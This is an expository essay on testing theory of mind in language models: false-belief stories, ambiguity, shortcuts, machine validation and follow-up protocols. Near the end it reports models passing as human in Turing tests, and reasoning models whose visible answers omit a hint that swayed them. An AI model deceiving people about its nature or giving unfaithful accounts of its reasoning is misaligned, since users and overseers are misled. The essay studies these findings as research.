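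People don't always match the answer key on ordinary false-belief stories either. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), people gave the expected answer 82.7% of the time, and the largest model tested did so 74.5% of the time. In *The Alignment Formula*, Zgreabăn (2024) found that people scored around 70% on a new set of stories, while small question-answering models reached at most about 50%. But in Strachan and colleagues' main experiment, people were nearly perfect on the standard stories. On the newly written ones, five of 51 people made one error each, typically an answer like "He'll look in the room", which is true but too vague to earn the point.

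A score of 70% could reflect ambiguous stories, tired participants or both. Careful readers' judgements give a better idea of how much ambiguity contributes. For *Jev-ToM* (2026), three postgraduate researchers with experience of such tests studied questions from several collections, together with possible reasons for each answer. All three examined 90 of the questions. They all accepted the official answer and its reason on 75 of these, but at least one of them accepted a different pairing of answer and reason on 30. These counts add up to 105, so on at least 15 questions all three accepted the official pairing and at least one also accepted another.

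### Which of Ullman's stories leave the most room?

Ullman's eight stories differ a great deal in how much room they leave for interpretation. The table lists them from most room to least, with the strongest argument for a different answer beside each.

| What Ullman changed | What could keep another answer open |
|---|---|
| Sam cannot read | She has no information about the contents, so any belief would be a guess |
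| The cat's containers are a glass chest and a clear plastic box | John may not have looked yet, and he "doesn't know what happened" |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John looks around the room, but the same line about not knowing follows |
| The bag is transparent | Sam may have paid attention only to the label |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John may doubt that Mark went through with it |
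| A friend whom Sam believes tells her what is in the bag | Sam may change her mind when she reads the label |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat may have moved again while both men were out |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam would have to forget what she had just done |

This order is a judgment, and other readers might swap some adjacent stories. It fits the human results for the four changes that Strachan and colleagues tested, where people failed the second and third stories in the table and passed the fifth and seventh. This is only mild support, because anyone who makes such a list now already knows those results.

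The last story leaves very little room for interpretation. It is odd that Sam would label a bag of popcorn "chocolate", but any explanation, such as that she is hiding it from someone, assumes that she knows what is in the bag. The story about Mark is nearly as clear. A cat might climb out of a box, but Mark has no reason to think that this one went back to the basket.

GPT-3.5's errors did not become rarer towards the bottom of the table, at least on the direct prompts, though they should have if ambiguity were their main cause. On those prompts, the model was about as confident in its wrong answers to the last two stories as in its wrong answers to the others. These two failures therefore count for more than the failure on the glass chest story, where many people gave the same answer as the model.

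### Should a model match the answer key or the spread of human answers?

Suppose 100 careful people read the transparent-bag story, and 75 answer "popcorn" and 25 answer "chocolate". Three imaginary models then answer the same question many times. The second column of the table shows how often each model matches the answer key. The third shows how far its share of "popcorn" answers is from the human share of 75%. The last shows how often its answer would match a randomly chosen reader's.

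| Model's answers | Matches the key | Distance from human share | Agrees with a random reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "popcorn" | 100% | 25 points | 75% |
| "Popcorn" three times in four | 75% | 0 points | 62.5% |
| Always "chocolate" | 0% | 75 points | 25% |

The first model is perfect when scored against the key, while the second looks unreliable, but the second is perfect when scored against the human spread. The first model is ahead again in the last column, because a model agrees with the most people by giving the most popular answer every time. (The second model's 62.5% is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25.) So the instruction to compare a model with people is incomplete unless it specifies whether the model should give the answer most people give or vary as people do.

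The third model gets no credit under the answer key, although a quarter of careful readers gave the same answer. This one story is too little evidence to conclude that the model can't work out what people believe. The evidence would be much stronger if the model also answered "chocolate" when Sam had filled the bag herself, because hardly any careful reader would give that answer.

Such a split is plausible. Strachan and colleagues first illustrated their faux pas test with a story in which Uncle Tom says he dislikes apple pie, apparently unaware that the pie baked for him is apple. A reviewer objected that it wasn't clear whether he knew. GPT-4 had lost points for similarly cautious answers. When Strachan and colleagues checked, they found that only 78.4% of people had given the expected answer, the second-lowest figure for any story in the test. They replaced the example with one on which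 92.2% had given the expected answer.

For another faux pas story, the researchers added a second acceptable answer. Alice tells Emma "I'm sorry about your story", not realizing that Emma hasn't heard who won a competition, and then backtracks. The question is whether Alice realized that Emma hadn't heard. She hadn't when she first spoke, but she seems to have by the end. Both people and models gave the second answer, so the researchers accepted it too. This is probably the best remedy when a second reading is clearly legitimate, because nobody has to decide how often a model should choose each reading.

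Scoring a model by how closely it matches people can also mislead. In one set of stories from the same study, the text gave no hint whether a character knew something. For example, Amanda meets Michael at a school reunion and asks him where the bar is. The question is whether she more likely knew or didn't know that he was the awkward boy from her English class. People declined to choose in 28 of 303 answers (9%), while GPT-4 declined in 42 of 90 (47%). Judged against people's answers, GPT-4 was far off, but "there is no way to tell" is arguably the most sensible answer. People's answers also reflect lapses of attention, which a model shouldn't get credit for reproducing.

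For these reasons *CoMMET* (2026), a test that combines text and images, treats its human results as a point of reference, not an upper limit. Its eight adult volunteers gave more varied answers than the models did. Free-form answers also leave room for interpretation, because somebody still has to grade them. On 89 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 that had divided the AI graders, human experts agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro 82% of the time, with GPT 5.4 55% and with Claude Opus 4.7 29%. The graders would agree more often across all the answers, but a model's score could still depend on which grader was used.

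### Can ambiguity explain the failures on clear questions?

People who rely on fixed tests can reasonably reply that researchers could drop the ambiguous questions and score models on the rest, which should still be plenty. In a second round of checking for *Jev-ToM*, the three annotators judged 249 questions and agreed unanimously on 211, and all 211 of those answers matched the official ones. However, these questions had already produced a correct answer earlier in the study, so they may have been clearer than average.

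*CogToM* (2026) compares human agreement with model accuracy across a wide range of theory-of-mind tasks. Two experts answered the questions separately, and the paper measured each task's clarity by the share of questions on which they agreed. For most tasks, the models' average accuracy was close to that share, so the models did worse where the experts disagreed more. We would expect this pattern if ambiguity, or plain difficulty, accounted for many of the models' errors.

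But some tasks did not follow this pattern. On several, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, while the models averaged only 30% to 80% accuracy. On others, the experts agreed on every question and the models were right less than 30% of the time. Two experts can overlook the same thing, and an average over many models doesn't show how well the best ones did. Even so, it is hard to attribute these scores to a second reasonable reading that neither expert chose.

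## What does a pass or a failure prove?

Even when a story has only one sensible answer, a model can give that answer without working out what anybody believes, or miss it for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Psychologists were arguing about both problems with testing children more than twenty years before anyone gave such stories to GPT-3.5.

### Two reasons to drop the test

Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, argued that psychologists should stop treating the false-belief test as a test of theory of mind. Their first reason is that passing also requires other abilities. To answer correctly about Sally and Anne, a child has to follow what two characters do, realize that Sally couldn't have seen the move, and remember both the old and the new location. The child also has to understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should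 look.

When researchers made the test easier, for example with a simpler question or a memory aid, three-year-olds often passed. This lowered the passing age by only six months to a year, so anyone who thought that children start to understand false beliefs at about four could reply that they start slightly earlier. But three-year-olds also fail some similar tasks that don't involve beliefs. In one, a child sees a marble go into a box, and a screen then hides the box and the basket next to it. In front of the screen, the experimenter puts another marble into a second box and moves it to a second basket. The child has to say where the marble behind the screen is. A three-year-old who gets this wrong has trouble ignoring what is in plain view, and might fail the Sally-Anne task for the same reason.

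*Reading minds versus following rules* (Saxe, Schulz and Jiang, 2006) describes one demand of the false belief task as choosing between competing answers and holding back the one that comes most readily. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much this demand explains young children's failures. *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) recounts that one side believes children acquire the concept of belief at around four, while the other believes younger children already have it but can't yet cope with the task.

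Bloom and German's second reason is that theory of mind covers more than false beliefs. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, with their parent either present or absent. When they later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been absent. They seem to have considered what the parent knew, at an age when children fail the standard test. Bloom and German suggest that psychologists may be obsessed with the test because it is the one measure of theory of mind that young children are bad at.

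They would still keep the test for narrower purposes. They think a failure reveals little about a child's abilities, but that it would be "big news" if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. That is reasonable for chimpanzees, which have few ways to pass without theory of mind, but not for language models, which have been trained on many stories about people with false beliefs.

### What is the test supposed to measure?

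A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Hu and colleagues describe two ways a theory of mind test can fall short. First, a model can be right for the wrong reasons. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. Second, a model can be wrong for the wrong reasons, usually because of an auxiliary demand, which is something the test requires besides the ability being tested. Kosinski gives a well-known example from intelligence testing, in which underprivileged children missed a question because they didn't know what a regatta was.

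Auxiliary demands depend on who is taking the test. A model has the whole story in front of it, so it should remember two locations more easily than a child. But it may have processed only text, and Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, think this explains many of the errors on Ullman's altered stories. They read the experiments by Pi and colleagues as evidence that models can represent beliefs but lack knowledge about things like transparent bags. However, the hint that helped GPT-4 most in those experiments was about what the character recognizes rather than the bag.

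Both kinds of error turned up in the faux pas test that Strachan and colleagues used. In one story, Lisa visits her friend Jill, who has just bought new curtains, and calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. In every story, the right answer is that the speaker didn't know.

Llama 2 scored 100% in fourteen of its fifteen runs, better than people did, while GPT-4 did worse than people. But when Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, Llama 2's advantage proved illusory, possibly because it tended to say that people don't know things. The GPT models hardly ever claimed that the speaker knew (two of 349 answers). They mostly said that the story didn't give enough information. When asked instead whether the speaker *more likely* knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. The original scores had therefore ranked the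 two models in the wrong order.

*What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (Quesque and Rossetti, 2020) reviewed the classic tests that psychologists use on people and concluded that most don't require anyone to represent another person's mental state. The review's two criteria, as summarized by Foulds, Khudiakova and Surtees (2026) in *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*, were that the task must involve attributing mental states to others and that the person taking it must keep those states separate from their own. A popular test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes doesn't qualify, according to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, because people can do it by recognizing and sorting expressions.

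False-belief tests meet both criteria. This is compatible with Bloom and German's complaint, since a task can require attributing a belief and also require many other things. But whether a task requires attributing a belief depends on whether the test-taker could solve it another way. The stories in Kosinski's first study seem to meet both criteria, yet the "always wrong" rule would have solved all of them.

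### How much should one answer change our minds?

The effect of shortcuts is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here for illustration. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. A model that has it passes a certain test with probability 0.9. A model that lacks it passes with probability 0.8, because there is a shortcut that usually works. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model which passes has the ability:

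(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%

Out of 100 such models, 18 would pass because they have the ability and 64 would pass without it, so a pass hardly changes how likely it is that the model has the ability.

Suppose a second test blocks the shortcut. It is a bit harder, so a model with the ability passes with probability 0.8, but a model without it passes with probability only 0.1. A pass now raises the chance that the model has the ability from 20% to 67%. The effect of a pass or a failure on that chance depends on how much more or less likely the result is with the ability than without it.

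| Result | Probability with the ability | Probability without it | Chance of the ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, and a shortcut usually works | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Pass, and shortcuts rarely work | 0.8 | 0.1 | 67% |
| Failure on an ambiguous story | 0.5 | 0.6 | 17% |
| Failure on a clear and easy story | 0.05 | 0.6 | 2% |

The third row could describe a story like the one about the glass chest, which many people get wrong. A model with the ability would often get it wrong too, so a failure barely lowers the chance that a model has the ability. The fourth row describes something more like the story in which Sam fills the bag and writes the label herself.

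Adding items to a weak test doesn't make it a strong one if the same shortcut solves all of them. Suppose the 0.8 in the first row arises because a model without the ability has a 60% chance of having learned a shortcut that always works on such stories, and otherwise guesses between two answers. Its chance of passing one item is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Over ten items, guessing almost never succeeds, but the shortcut still works every time, so the chance of passing all ten is still about 0.6. If a model with the ability passes all ten with probability 0.9, the chance that a model has the ability is 27% after ten passes, compared with 22% after one.

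Passing another thirty items of the same kind would leave the probability at 27%. Wrongly treating the items as independent would give 45% after ten passes and 97% after forty. This is why Kosinski's true-belief controls improved his test more than extra false-belief stories would have.

### Should one striking failure outweigh many passes?

Ullman uses an example from arithmetic to explain why a clear failure should count for more than a good average. Suppose somebody claims that a machine has learned to multiply. It answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but completely fails on 213 × 261. Its score is still above 99%. But a general method for multiplying should work on other numbers too, so the failure suggests that the machine had memorized the answers to the easy questions.

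The invented figures partly support him. On the test with the shortcut, a pass raised the chance from 20% to 22%, while a failure would have lowered it to 11%. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass when most models would pass the test anyway.

One objection is that people fail hard items too. Most adults know how to multiply 213 by 261, but few could do it in their heads. Adults also make mistakes about false beliefs. In a task that Foulds and colleagues describe, Vicki leaves her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister moves it to a red one and rearranges the containers. Adults then estimate the chance that Vicki will look first in each container. In the original study, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom found that adults who knew where the violin was overestimated the chance that Vicki would look there, but nobody would conclude that these adults have no theory of mind.

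In multiplication, we can tell whether someone made a slip or doesn't know the method. A person who knows the method will usually get the right answer with pencil and paper, and their wrong answers are often off by only a digit or two. Pencil and paper don't help someone who has only memorized a multiplication table. Likewise, failing an altered story is stronger evidence that a model lacks theory of mind if the change didn't make the story harder for someone who has it.

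Ullman's stories vary a lot by this standard. He points out that it is as easy to reason about Mark, who moved the cat, as about John. Getting Mark wrong after getting John right is therefore more like failing 7 × 3 after getting 3 × 7 right than like failing 213 × 261. The glass chest story is closer to multiplying large numbers in one's head, since people also do badly on it. Ullman seems to have since accepted part of this objection. A 2025 paper he co-wrote recommends measuring how well people do on such stories instead of assuming that they would be nearly perfect.

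Another approach is to test the same reasoning in two ways. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of people's actions were also often inconsistent with its inferences about their mental states. These results are better evidence that a model lacks theory of mind than a failure on a harder story would be, though two tasks with the same logic aren't always equally difficult. GPT-4o is also an older model, so the results are little evidence about current ones.

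Kosinski objects to Ullman's method on other grounds. He compares the tasks a model fails to white swans and the tasks it solves to black swans. Finding a few white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones or show how common each kind is. He is right that eight stories can't show that GPT-3.5 never worked out what a character believed. But a few clear failures are enough to refute the claim that a model can do this reliably. To find out how often it fails, researchers need a systematic set of stories, which Ullman didn't provide.

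### Can a test be valid for children but not for models?

Kosinski's first study left readers with two possible conclusions if models pass the tests that psychologists use for theory of mind. Either the models have theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it. According to Ullman, Kosinski chose the first. In a later, more cautious paper, Kosinski accepts that memory of similar stories and unknown language patterns probably explain some of the correct answers, and he considers it possible that models also genuinely track mental states.

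Ullman argues that we don't have to choose either option, even if future models pass everything. We can accept that the tests work for children and still doubt a model that passes them, because we know other things about children and models. Children learn from far less language, and we have reason to think that they are built differently. He compares this to hearing "have a nice day". It would be rude to ignore a person who says this, but nobody owes a reply to a recording set off by a motion detector. (Behind this lies an argument by the philosopher Ned Block that intelligence depends on inner processes as well as behaviour.)

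Hu and colleagues give a similar example. Psychologists place a child or an animal with a red dot on its forehead in front of a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognizes itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognizes itself, or that the test is useless for children.

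Judging the same pass differently for children and models need not be a double standard, because the value of a pass depends on how likely the test-taker was to pass without the ability. If that probability is 0.1 for children and 0.8 for models, to use the invented figures, a pass is good evidence about a child and poor evidence about a model. The argument's weakness is that someone has to show that the probability for models really is high. We can read the robot's program, but for a language model, "it may have used a shortcut" is only a suspicion until someone finds the shortcut or a story on which the model fails. Without that requirement, people could use Ullman's argument to dismiss any result.

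The test also may not work so well for children. Some developmental psychologists have found that four- and five-year-olds who pass false-belief tests make systematic mistakes when a character's belief is true. These children may be using a rule that happens to give the right answer when the character is mistaken.

Ullman recommends presuming strongly that models lack theory of mind, because people see minds too easily, just as they see faces in clouds. If a sceptic starts with a 1% probability that a model has theory of mind, instead of 20%, one pass on the better of the two invented tests raises it to only 7%. But passes on three such tests that share no shortcut raise it to 84%, so even a strong sceptic should change their mind if the evidence is varied enough.

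Rejecting the false-belief test, the other side of Kosinski's dilemma, is also less drastic than it sounds. Child psychology carried on after Bloom and German rejected it as a test of theory of mind in 2000, for reasons unrelated to language models. They still considered it a difficult test of one aspect of how people understand minds. On that view, a model that passes a well-controlled version deserves credit for predicting what somebody with a false belief will do, at least in short stories. The other abilities that theory of mind involves have to be tested separately.

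### The case for a fixed score

Scores are still worth using because a fixed test, with the same stories, questions and answer key for every model, has advantages that are hard to get any other way.

The most basic advantage of a test is that other people can repeat it, which they can't do with an impression formed in a private conversation with a chatbot. Kosinski published his tasks, his code and the instructions he gave his research assistants. He also set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. This helped critics such as Ullman, who could start from the exact wording of two of the stories, change them and measure the same probabilities. When GPT-3.5 gave different answers, the changes to the stories were the likely cause. Ullman thanks Kosinski for making this possible.

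A fixed test also allows comparisons between models. Kosinski gave the same tasks to eleven models, so the rise from no tasks solved to three quarters can't be due to later models getting easier questions. In free conversation, a later model might do better only because the questioner had changed.

Another advantage is that the tester has to commit to the test items before seeing the results. Kosinski's original stories date from August 2021, over a year before the release of the GPT-3.5 model that first did well on them, so nobody can have chosen them to suit that model. He later revised the stories, so the commitment was only partial, but the revisions lowered the scores.

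An answer key also protects against generous readings, because chatbots write fluently and a sympathetic reader can often find some sense in which a vague answer is right. Kosinski's key ruled out such a reading even for the detective's "valuable evidence". With a key, a hostile reader can't explain away a correct answer either.

Finally, a fixed test makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. Hu and colleagues compare the field to a game of "Whac-a-Model with changing hammers", in which new models keep appearing and researchers keep hitting them with new tests. Every model will probably fail some tests and pass others, so critics and enthusiasts can both find support for their views if they choose the test after seeing the model. If they agree in advance on what counts as passing, one side will have to admit it was wrong.

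These are good reasons to use fixed scores, but they don't make a test valid. Llama 2's near-perfect result on the faux pas test was misleading even though it came out almost the same every time. A fixed test also becomes less useful once developers can train models on it. Agreeing on a pass mark in advance only helps if the test measures the right thing, which somebody has to check first.

### Checking a test for patterns that only a machine would use

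Test designers usually have people check that their questions are clear and have the right answers. People may not notice that the right answer tends to share more words with the question than the wrong one does, but a language model could pick up on this. *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) calls the search for such patterns machine validation.

In a survey of sixteen recent studies that test language models for theory of mind, almost all had checked for problems that a person would notice, but fewer than half had checked for patterns that only a machine might use. Every study that found models did better than people had left out this second kind of check.

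This is suggestive, but the categories are rough. Four of the sixteen studies had no human scores for comparison, so Soubki and Rambow had to guess how people would have done. They list *ToMBench* as a test on which models never beat people, although GPT-4 beat people on its false-belief questions. They also count the study by Strachan and colleagues as one without machine checks, even though its follow-up tests exposed Llama 2's apparent bias. Careful designers may also write harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

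In a more direct experiment, Soubki and Rambow trained three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5, with between 110 and 248 million parameters) on some of the questions from a test and measured how well they answered the rest. Models had reportedly outscored people on two of the tests (in one case, this is the researchers' guess), but not on two others. The table shows the average for the three models.

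| Test | Had models beaten people? | Accuracy of the small models |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | yes (a guess) | 97% to 100%, depending on the type of question |
| BigToM | yes | 93% to 97%, depending on the version |
| FANToM | no | 66% on yes-or-no questions, 49% on multiple choice |
| Common-ToM | no | 61% |

These small models probably didn't learn to reason about minds from a few thousand questions. A larger version of GPT-2 had solved none of Kosinski's tasks. Soubki and Rambow conclude that SimpleToM and BigToM either are much easier than the other two tests or contain patterns that reveal the answers.

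However, the experiment doesn't show that large models use these patterns. The small models learned from thousands of answered questions. A large model usually gets each question without any such training, so it may not have learned that, say, the longer answer is usually right in this test. It could use that pattern only if it had learned to favor longer answers elsewhere or had seen the test during training. In terms of the invented figures, Soubki and Rambow have shown that a shortcut exists, but not how likely a large model is to use it.

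They recommend that designers think about possible shortcuts from the start, add irrelevant sentences and reworded versions, and include some questions that nobody should be able to answer. Designers should also always train a small model on the finished test. If the small model does surprisingly well, something is probably wrong with the test, but even if it does badly, the test may still contain patterns that a larger model could find.

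## What can open-ended questioning show?

In open-ended probing, the tester questions a model freely and follows up on its answers, instead of asking a fixed question with a fixed set of answers. A model that answers "chocolate" about the transparent bag may have missed that Sam can see the popcorn, or it may have imagined her glancing only at the label. A fixed question gets the same answer in both cases, but a follow-up question might distinguish them.

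### What can a follow-up add?

In the 2024 online discussion of the transparent-bag story, one participant gave several models a version in which Sam has opened the bag and eaten from it. Some models still answered "chocolate", but in full sentences. One reply said that Sam can see the popcorn but that "she may still trust the label". Another concluded that preconceptions can override the senses. A third said Sam would be disappointed "when she opens the bag and finds popcorn".

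A multiple-choice test would treat these as the same mistake. But the first two replies mention that the popcorn is visible, and their only error is concluding that Sam would believe the label anyway. That conclusion is strange, given that Sam has just eaten popcorn, but it doesn't come from ignorance about clear plastic. The third reply gets the order of events wrong even on a charitable reading of the story, since Sam has already opened the bag.

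A tester can also ask what would change the model's answer, then check whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. If a model explains its answer by saying that Sam only glanced at the label, that answer should change to "popcorn" once the story adds that she studied the contents.

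Another useful follow-up is to ask whether the story has a clear answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on questions that lacked a necessary premise. Most models wrote early in their reasoning that the question might be unsolvable, but they seldom declined to answer it. An answer alone can therefore leave out a doubt that a direct question would reveal.

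People began to try this on Ullman's stories almost as soon as he published them. In February 2023, intrepidadventurer, a user of the forum LessWrong, reported in *intrepidadventurer's Shortform* (2023) that they had reproduced the failures. The user then asked questions built around the phrase "explain Sam's theory of mind" and got "much more cohesive answers". The two-paragraph post includes none of the answers, so readers can't tell whether they were also more accurate. Including that phrase also gives away that the question is about what Sam thinks, and the test was partly meant to check whether the model could work that out for itself.

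### Eleven models and 73 children

In a more careful study, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) asked eleven models and 73 children aged seven to ten the same open questions. On the Sally-Anne stories, the models and the younger children first said where a character would look or go, and then answered "Why?". A correct prediction earned one point. Two expert raters agreed on a score of 0 to 2 for the reason, and the researchers rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1.

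Some stories tested second-order beliefs, meaning what one character believes about another character's beliefs. The table compares the models with the children.

| Test | Example question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, first-order | Where will Sally look for the ball? | Children averaged 0.45. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2 did much better |
| Sally-Anne, second-order | Where does Sally think Anne went to buy ice cream? | Children averaged 0.23. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better, but most models did not |
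| Strange Stories | Why does a girl who wanted a rabbit say she is happy with books? | GPT-4 was nearly perfect, and several other large models matched or beat the children |
| Imposing Memory | True or false: Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew where the shop was | Only GPT-4 did well |

A child who gave the right answer but no usable reason earned only a third of the points, so the children's Sally-Anne scores look poor for an age at which most pass the standard test. The children also had to read the stories on a screen and type their replies, which accounts for part of the models' lead.

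Van Duijn and colleagues also varied how far the stories were from the originals. Some versions changed only names and objects, while others were new stories about the same kind of mental state. On new second-order stories, even GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored well below the children. On the Strange Stories, which involve white lies, jokes and sarcasm, the larger models' scores hardly changed with distance from the originals. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that this is because the training text was full of such language.

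Models that did badly on the closed questions also did badly on the open ones, so asking "Why?" hardly changed which models looked good. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) found something similar with medical questions, where multiple-choice and free-text scores had a correlation of about 0.95 across 23 models.

This is a good argument for fixed tests if the aim is to rank models. But, as with Kosinski's two types of task, we would expect a high correlation among models that differ so much in ability, and a few of them may still do much better in one format. GPT-3, for example, did much worse in this study than in Kosinski's. Van Duijn and colleagues think this is probably because Kosinski had the model complete a sentence, whereas they asked it open questions.

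Neither study asked follow-up questions beyond a fixed list, either. Free-text answers add little if the tester treats them like multiple choice. *TactfulToM* (2025), a test about white lies, collected free-text answers and then matched each one to the closest prepared option.

### The Turing test as the limiting case

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then decides which is the person. The judge can ask anything and follow up on any answer. If judges can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes.

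In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each judge had five minutes to chat with both parties at once. Some models were told to convince the judge they were human and were given background information such as recent news. Others were also told to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were paying attention. In a later study, 205 people chatted for fifteen minutes per game.

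| Machine | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not run |
| GPT-5 with persona | not run | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not run |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not run |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not run |

At 50%, judges do no better than chance. All three models with the persona passed, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people.

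To win, the machine has to give the judge a false belief, and it can do that best by working out what the judge expects a person to be like. Jones and Bergen had already worked out much of this and put it in the persona, so the result is weaker evidence of theory of mind than it may seem. When GPT-4.5 had to find a convincing manner for itself, its success rate was half as high. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

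Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine passes only if it seems more human than half of the people it competes with. That is a good reason to take the result seriously as a measure of how human the models seem, but it doesn't show that the judges tested for an understanding of minds. The judges made small talk in 61% of games, and in half they asked about things like the other party's opinions, feelings and experiences. Models can draw on an enormous amount of writing about such experiences, and these questions were among the least effective at exposing the models.

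The reasons judges gave most often were about style, such as a typo. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. The Turing test lets judges ask open-ended questions, but each conversation produces only a verdict on whether the speaker is human. It would be better evidence about theory of mind if the judges had to ask what other people believe and score the answers.

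### Does the questioner do the work?

A follow-up can supply the inference the model failed to make, as the added sentence about recognizing did for GPT-4 in the SCALPEL experiments. A helpful questioner could give a similar hint without noticing. Even "Why?" can be a hint, as it seems to have been when Claude changed its answer about Jake's toys. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain a decision may influence the decision.

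Evaluators should write follow-up questions in advance and ask them after right answers as well as wrong ones. If asking "Why?" makes a model change right answers to wrong ones as often as wrong answers to right ones, the model is probably just reacting to being questioned. Extra reasoning doesn't always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with other models from the same series. The reasoning models did better on *ToMBench*, but they did worse in every pairing on ToMATO, another theory-of-mind test.

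Graders may also be generous to a fluent answer. In *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding based on videos, Claude Opus 5 averaged 52 words per open answer and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 16. Claude scored higher on these answers, 76 to 67, but on the 38 questions where both earned full marks, Gemini's reasons were better supported, 97 to 90. Claude's longer answers may have been more complete, so these scores don't prove that the grading was unfair, but they do show why the answer and the reason need separate scores.

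Selected conversations also mislead. In the 2024 discussion, Claude Sonnet answered "chocolate" at one point and "popcorn" at another, so a critic and an admirer could each have posted a genuine example. The participant who started the discussion ran a modified GPT-2 a hundred times. A keyword search found 81 answers of "popcorn", but reading the replies reduced the count to 72 because some were inconclusive. Testers should therefore repeat every question many times, read the answers and publish them all.

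### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The most serious problem is that a model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) uses a standard distinction between a plausible explanation, which sounds reasonable to people, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model decided. "Sam trusts the label" could be plausible without being faithful, for example if the model answered "chocolate" only because the story resembles others it has seen.

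*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of twelve reasoning models. In 55% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its private reasoning but not in its visible answer. In another 12%, it mentioned the hint in neither. Anyone reading only the answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of these cases.

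However, an explanation can be incomplete and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The observer, which is another model, then predicts the first model's answer about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

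(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raised an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, on 7,000 pairs of questions and found scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

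Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

None of these questions were about what somebody believes, so the figures may not apply to Sam, but the method does. The explanation that Sam believes labels implies that the model should answer differently when Sam can't read the label. A tester can check that without having to trust the explanation.

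### A protocol for the popcorn story

The following design combines these remedies. Testers give the model the transparent-bag story and ask it to explain in its own words what Sam believes is in the bag. They then ask five follow-up questions, fixed in advance, each in a fresh copy of the chat that contains only the story, the first question and the model's answer, so that no follow-up can give away the answer to another. They repeat the procedure twenty times.

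| Follow-up question | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do you think so? | Connects the answer to what Sam sees or reads | Mentions the label or the clear plastic, but not what Sam makes of it | Only restates what is in the bag, or contradicts the story |
| What change to the story would change your answer? | Changes what Sam sees, reads or knows, and explains why that matters | Names a relevant change without explaining it | Names an irrelevant change or none |
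| Suppose the label is turned to the wall, so Sam can't read it. What does she believe is in the bag? | Popcorn, because she can see it | Popcorn, without a reason | Chocolate |
| Suppose the label is turned to the wall and the bag is made of thick brown paper. What does she believe is in it? | She has no way to know | Names a food, but calls it a guess | Popcorn or chocolate, as a firm belief |
| Could a careful reader answer the first question differently? | Yes, and names a real gap, such as whether Sam looks past the label | Yes, without naming a gap | No, or names a gap that the story rules out |

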